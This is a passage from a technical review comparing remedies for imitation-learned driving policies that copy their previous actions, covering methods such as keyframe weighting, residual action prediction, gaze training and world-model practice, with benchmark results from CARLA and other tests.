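Wen and colleagues' own remedy, keyframe weighting, keeps all the inputs. It gives each changepoint more weight in training because, by their rough condition, a model learns to copy when changepoints are too rare to matter.

They first train a small network $\psi$ to predict the expert's action from the expert's past actions alone, without any images. Its squared error at each recorded frame is the "action prediction error":

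$$\mathrm{APE}_t = \big(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \ldots) - a_t\big)^2$$

The error stays near zero while the driver keeps doing the same thing. It jumps when the driver does something that the past actions didn't foreshadow, such as pulling away at a green light. For driving, Wen and colleagues gave the 10% of frames with the largest errors a weight $w_t$ of 5, and all other frames a weight of 1. They then trained the real policy $\pi_\theta$ on the observation history $\tilde{o}_t$ as usual, with the weighted loss

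$$\min_\theta \sum_t w_t \big(\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t) - a_t\big)^2$$

Suppose only the two changepoints in the invented drive get the extra weight. The copier's error rises from 0.83% to 4.0%, while the error of the policy that brakes 0.3 seconds early stays at about 1.2%. Minimizing the training error now means choosing the policy that responds to the road.

The CARLA test used NoCrash's dense traffic. Policies with a history received the current image and six earlier ones. Every policy also had Codevilla's speed prediction, so any gain is in addition to the effect of that remedy. Wen and colleagues trained each method three times. The table gives averages per 100 drives.

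| Method | Completed, speed given | Crashes, speed given | Completed, speed withheld | Crashes, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 42.7 | 48.4 | 9.2 | 84.7 |
| Image history | 33.0 | 52.1 | 25.7 | 60.9 |
| History, keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 42.6 | 36.8 | 45.3 |
| History, dropout | 34.0 | 60.2 | 25.3 | 66.8 |
| History, adversarial remedy | 35.7 | 50.3 | 27.4 | 59.2 |
| History, DAgger | 35.2 | 60.0 | 28.3 | 62.7 |

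When the policies were given the speed reading, keyframe weighting only brought the history policy back up to the level of the single-image policy. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed was the main information a history could add in these recordings, most of which show light traffic. When they withheld the speed, the history became useful, and keyframe weighting made it considerably more useful.

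DAgger did surprisingly badly, given that it has the expert correct the policy's own driving. The expert labelled 120,000 frames, while 100 hours of recordings at ten frames a second contain 3.6 million. If Wen and colleagues trained on all the recordings, the corrections made up only about 3% of the data, which may have been too little to change what the policy learned.

It is less clear that keyframe weighting reduces stalls. If each drive ended at its first crash, as NoCrash requires, the drives that neither succeeded nor crashed must have timed out. Timeouts would then have fallen from about 15 with the plain history policy to 14 with keyframe weighting when the policies received the car's speed, and risen from about 13 to 18 when they didn't. The extra completed drives would have come entirely or almost entirely from fewer crashes, although the method's main example is a car that won't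 restart at a green light.

Chuang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on keyframe weighting, later retested it without speed as an input and got the opposite pattern. Timeouts fell from 36 to 25, while collisions rose from 30 to 34. The plain policy's timeouts varied widely between training runs, so we can't tell from either study which failure the method prevents.

The evidence that the weighting reduces copying is better. Wen and colleagues used a predictability test like the one in their 2020 paper. With the speed reading, the prediction error was 0.0160 for the expert, 0.0097 for the plain history policy and 0.0119 for the weighted one. The weighted policy was less predictable than the plain one but more predictable than the expert.

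Emphasizing the wrong frames can make driving worse. When the policy received the speed reading, giving more weight to rare types of action cut completed drives from 33 to 20, and repeatedly emphasizing whatever frames the policy got wrong cut them to 3. When keyframes were given a very large weight, the car sometimes failed even to keep its lane. Wen and colleagues warn that noisy recordings could also cause problems, because an accidental twitch of the wheel looks like a changepoint.

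The method adds less than 15 minutes of computation and needs no new labels. But Wen and colleagues chose the weight and the 10% threshold by running the resulting policies and comparing their performance, so they still needed a simulator. Weights of 4 and 6 gave success rates within about two points of the rate for the chosen weight of 5, so the exact weight doesn't seem to matter much.

### A memory trained to predict the change

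Chuang and colleagues used two networks to try to keep the past action out of the features the policy uses. A memory network receives the current image and six earlier ones, and learns to predict how much the action changes, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. The policy network receives only the current image and the memory network's internal features $m_t$, and learns to predict the action itself. A "stop-gradient" between them prevents the policy's training from altering the memory network.

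The correct output for the memory network is zero whether the driver keeps braking or keeps cruising. Recording the driver's previous action therefore helps the network little, and detecting events that make drivers change their action helps it more.

Formally, the aim is for $m_t$ to carry as much information as possible about the current action beyond what the previous action already provides. This quantity has a lower bound,

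$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \geq H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so training only has to reduce the second, which means predicting the change as well as possible.

This doesn't guarantee that the past action disappears from the memory. When the road is clear in the invented drive, the right change is "release the brake" if the driver was braking and "no change" if the driver was cruising. Knowing the previous action helps to predict that change, so keeping it in the memory can still help. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they measured how well a small network could recover the previous action from the features. The mean squared error was 0.0483 for the plain history policy, 0.0504 with keyframe weighting and 0.0750 for their memory, so the memory held less of this information.

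They withheld the speed reading throughout. The table shows how drives ended in NoCrash's dense traffic, in the training town and weather. The figures are per 100 drives, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Completed | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| Image history | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| History, dropout | 35.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 |
| History, adversarial remedy | 31.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
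| History, keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| History, DAgger | 42.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

Residual action prediction was the only remedy here that reduced both timeouts and collisions. When a car using it went through a junction, the light was green 66% of the time, compared with 31% for the plain history policy, so the car wasn't avoiding stalls by ignoring traffic lights.

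Chuang and colleagues also ran one of the most direct tests of inertia in the driving literature. They took recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced every earlier image with a copy of the current one. This made the car appear stationary without changing the current scene. The plain history policy switched to stopping in 41% of cases, the keyframe version in 23%, and the new one in 16%. A stationary car on a clear road should set off, so most of these switches are probably errors. The test is open-loop, but it isolates the effect of apparent motion, which whole-drive scores can't do.

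Predicting the change in action may account for less of the gain than the method's name suggests. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory to predict the previous action instead, which should have been the worst possible target, the policy still completed 47 drives in 100. That is much closer to the full method's 52 than to the plain history policy's 34, and the gap between 47 and 52 is about as large as the previous-action version's variation between trainings. Removing the stop-gradient lowered the result to 45. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from giving the main network only the current image and limiting how it can use the history. Adding a second network isn't enough by itself, since a two-network version with the full history in both halves completed only 24.

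Nearly half of the drives in the familiar town still failed. In a new town, the policy completed 26 of 100 drives in dense traffic, compared with 15 for the plain history policy. It appears to have crashed slightly more often than the plain policy there, but the plain policy's reported outcomes add up to 111 per 100 drives, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The method's main drawbacks are that it needs a second image network and a history of images. The car's speed was never an input, so the results don't show whether the method would help a policy that receives speed directly.

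### Recording where the driver looks

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used human gaze to teach a policy which parts of an image matter. People drove in CARLA while an eye tracker under the monitor recorded their gaze. For each frame, the researchers made a soft mask around the points where the driver was looking, had just looked or was about to look. They then trained the policy with penalties for choosing the wrong action and for internal activity that didn't match the mask. The policy doesn't need gaze data once it is driving.

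The researchers chose the ten of Bench2Drive's 44 tasks that they thought had the most potential for causal confusion, and collected 20 demonstrations of each. The 200 demonstrations last 71 minutes in total, or about 21 seconds each. Gaze training raised the driving score by 8.2% over behaviour cloning on routes from the recordings, and by 8.5% on unseen routes with other combinations of weather and light. Both gains were larger than those of the other gaze methods tested.

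The selection makes sense for checking whether the idea can work, but it probably exaggerates the benefit for driving in general. If gaze made no difference in the other 34 tasks, the average gain over all 44 would be a little under 2%. Each method also has only one trained model, and Codevilla and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone can alter success rates by more than this. The results are encouraging for the chosen tasks but don't establish a typical gain.

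Human gaze data is well suited to correcting for a misleading object in the image. In 15 Atari games, using it raised scores by an average of 13% over cloning, and by 27% when the experimenters drew the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Human players don't look at that symbol, so training with the gaze mask leads the policy to ignore it. Gaze is less suited to a speed reading, which isn't in the image, or to the motion between two frames, which is spread across the whole image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their gaze method isn't designed for the copycat problem. It could still help a stopped car indirectly, by drawing the network's attention to the traffic light.

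Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes steers toward the next point on the route instead of following the planner's path. Without this route-based steering, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. The flaw could hide failures when other remedies are tested on Bench2Drive with planners that output a path. It shouldn't affect the policies in *GABRIL*, which output their own steering.

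### Robot arms that use the past too little

Some newer policies may need the opposite treatment. The diffusion policies that Torne and colleagues tested on robot arms depended on their previous actions 10 to 100 times more weakly than the human demonstrators did. Their proposed remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so it has to retain information about what it has done. When the policy runs, it can also generate several plans and choose the one whose reconstructed past actions best match those the arm took. Choosing among five plans instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult simulated tasks.

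On four real tasks that required memory, such as moving exactly two scoops of material, a policy with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average. A policy without a history succeeded 15% of the time, and one with a history but no past-token prediction almost always failed at three of the four tasks.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, dispute part of the explanation. They trained nearly 200 policies for robot arms and found that a long history did the most harm when there were few demonstrations or when the policy used a network design like Torne's. With a different design and more data, the harm shrank or disappeared. All their ordinary policies predicted past actions, yet some still failed. They also found that freezing the image network after training it on short histories contributed to the success,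 whereas Torne and colleagues had presented this step as a way to save memory and time.

Neither study tested driving. Past-token prediction trains a network to keep the information that the adversarial remedy removes, so it might make latching worse in a driving policy that already copies its last action. It would be sensible to check first whether the policy's actions are more or less predictable than the expert's.

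### Practising in a learned model

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024) exposed their policy to its own mistakes during training without running a driving simulator. They trained it together with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action.

Training uses recorded clips of 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds. At each step, one part of the system summarizes the recorded situation as 512 numbers, and the world model predicts their values after the policy's own action. The next step sometimes starts from this prediction instead of the recording. Training penalizes differences between the predicted and recorded situations, and can trace the penalty back through the world model to earlier actions. As with DriveMLP's reward, a policy does worse the longer it stays put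 while the recorded driver pulls away.

In CARLA's Town02, the policy completed 80% of its routes without a crash, compared with 30% for a cloned policy with the same architecture. The average driving scores were closer, at 80 and 70. Popov and colleagues also overrode the steering for 0.3 seconds at a time. In the example they show, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while the other policy recovered and finished the route. In their experience, ten times as much data doesn't fix the cloned policy.

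Copying wasn't measured and stalls weren't counted, so much of the gain may come from better steering. In a separate test in a town held out from training, the world-model policy covered 100% of its route distance, so it can't have stalled permanently. The cloned policy wasn't run in that test. Clips of 1.2 seconds are also too short to include a needless ten-second stop and the recovery from it.

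The method needs no extra expert labels, but it does need a lot of computation. Training took five days on 16 high-end GPUs for CARLA, and 15 days on 64 of them for 450 hours of real driving.

### Training on the planner's own speed

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) counted stalls while adapting an existing diffusion planner to a new car and city. They had 51 minutes of recorded human driving from the new car. When they fine-tuned the planner on such recordings in the ordinary way, it learned to use its acceleration input, which showed that the human had begun to brake, as a cue to slow down. They confirmed this by changing only that input and keeping the images fixed.

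They responded by setting the acceleration to zero in half of the training examples and adding noise to it in the rest, much as a state dropout encoder would. They also calculated the car's other motion inputs from past positions only. Then they added reinforcement learning, in which the planner receives recorded images but has to live with its own speed and position:

$$\tau_k = p(o_k, \tilde{s}_k), \qquad \tilde{s}_{k+1} = T\big(\tilde{s}_k, \tau_k^{[0,\Delta]}\big)$$

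Here $o_k$ is the recorded image, $\tilde{s}_k$ is the car's state resulting from the planner's earlier choices, and $\tau_k$ is the new plan. The function $T$ gives the car's next state after it follows the first $\Delta$ seconds of the plan. The reward depends on how well the resulting drive goes and on whether the planner changes speed about as much as human drivers do in similar conditions.

The closed-loop test had 90 events of four seconds each, with camera images generated to match the planner's movements. Zhu and colleagues counted a stall if the car came to rest after covering less than half the distance the human had, unless it had a good reason to stop. This definition agreed with manual inspection in 47 of 48 events. An event can involve more than one kind of failure.

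| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for each plan separately | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then practice with generated images | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then practice with recorded images | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

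Imitation eliminated stalls but nearly doubled collisions, possibly because the planner now tended to speed up. On average, the first part of its plan was 0.64 metres per second faster than the car's current speed, and it made a new plan every 0.53 seconds. A car that always plans to go slightly faster than it is going will rarely stay stopped, but it will also have collisions. After practice with its own speed, this bias almost disappeared.

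When the released planner skipped the imitation stage and practised with its own speed, it had the fewest collisions of all (0.7%) but stalled in 14.1% of events.

The failure counts are small, since 10% of 90 events is only nine stalls. Zhu and colleagues also chose half of the events because the released planner had failed on them in an open-loop test, which makes later versions look better. On 180 events from NAVSIM, also chosen by how the released planner failed, imitation cut stalls from 28.3% to zero and collisions from 10.6% to 4.4%, so removing stalls doesn't always cause more crashes. Zhu and colleagues report no closed-loop results for a planner that kept its true acceleration input during imitation, so the effect of hiding that input is unknown. A four-second test also can't show whether a stalled car would eventually have restarted.

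*OPTED* (2026) attributes the heavy computation in closed-loop reinforcement learning to the large number of trial steps and the need to render camera images at each one. It proposes DAgger-style training to reduce the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues avoid rendering during training, which cuts the time for one practice run from 17 seconds to 0.9 seconds. Their method works only while the car stays close to the recorded path, so it suits runs of a few seconds.

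Moving too early now seems to be at least as common a problem as failing to move. Zhu and colleagues tested 13 other planners on recordings from the new car. Nine of them planned to drive into the stationary car ahead in at least half of the frames in which the human was waiting in a queue. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot, which had often stalled, and examined the adapted version's at-fault front collisions. Of the 35 in which they knew the human's timing, the policy was earlier than the human in 31, typically by two seconds. They suspect that a minimum speed imposed on the policy was partly responsible.

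### The remedies compared

The gains in this table are measured against different baselines and in different tests, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better remedy. Figures for completed drives are per 100 drives.

| Remedy | What it needs | Closed-loop test | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing motion history | Nothing extra | Lyft scenes | Scenes with a collision: 20.3% to 3.3% | Lost memory; a camera policy without speed crashed far more |
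| Past-motion dropout | Motion history | Lyft scenes; CARLA dense traffic | Scenes with a collision: 20.3% to 14.1%; completed drives in CARLA: 34 to 36 | More collisions in CARLA |
| Speed prediction | Recorded speed | CARLA, empty streets, new town and weather | Completed drives: 66 to 90 | Little gain in regular traffic; some stalls remain |
| Keyframe weighting | Recorded actions | CARLA dense traffic | Completed drives: 33 to 43 with speed, 26 to 37 without | Test drives to choose the weights; sensitive to noisy recordings |
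| Residual action prediction | Image history | CARLA dense traffic, no speed reading | Completed drives: 34 to 52 | A second image network |
| Adversarial remedy | Recorded actions | CARLA dense traffic, no speed reading | Completed drives: 26 to 27 in one study, 34 to 31 in another | Hard to train on images |
| DAgger | Expert labels on the policy's own driving | CARLA dense traffic, no speed reading | Completed drives: 26 to 28 in one study, 34 to 43 in another | At least 120,000 labels; a simulator; slightly more collisions |
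| Gaze training | Eye tracking during recording | Ten chosen Bench2Drive tasks | Driving score: up 8.2% | Extra recording equipment; not designed for latching |
| Past-token prediction | Past actions and images | Four real robot-arm tasks | Success: 15% with no history, 70% with the remedy | Slower decisions; untested on cars |
| Learned world model | Recorded clips | CARLA Town02 | Routes without a crash: 30% to 80% | 80 processor-days of training; stalls not counted |
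| Practice with the planner's own speed | Recordings from the new car and a reconstruction of the traffic | 90 four-second events | Stalls: 10.0% to 1.5%; collisions: 4.4% to 1.9% | An added reinforcement-learning stage; suits only short practice runs |
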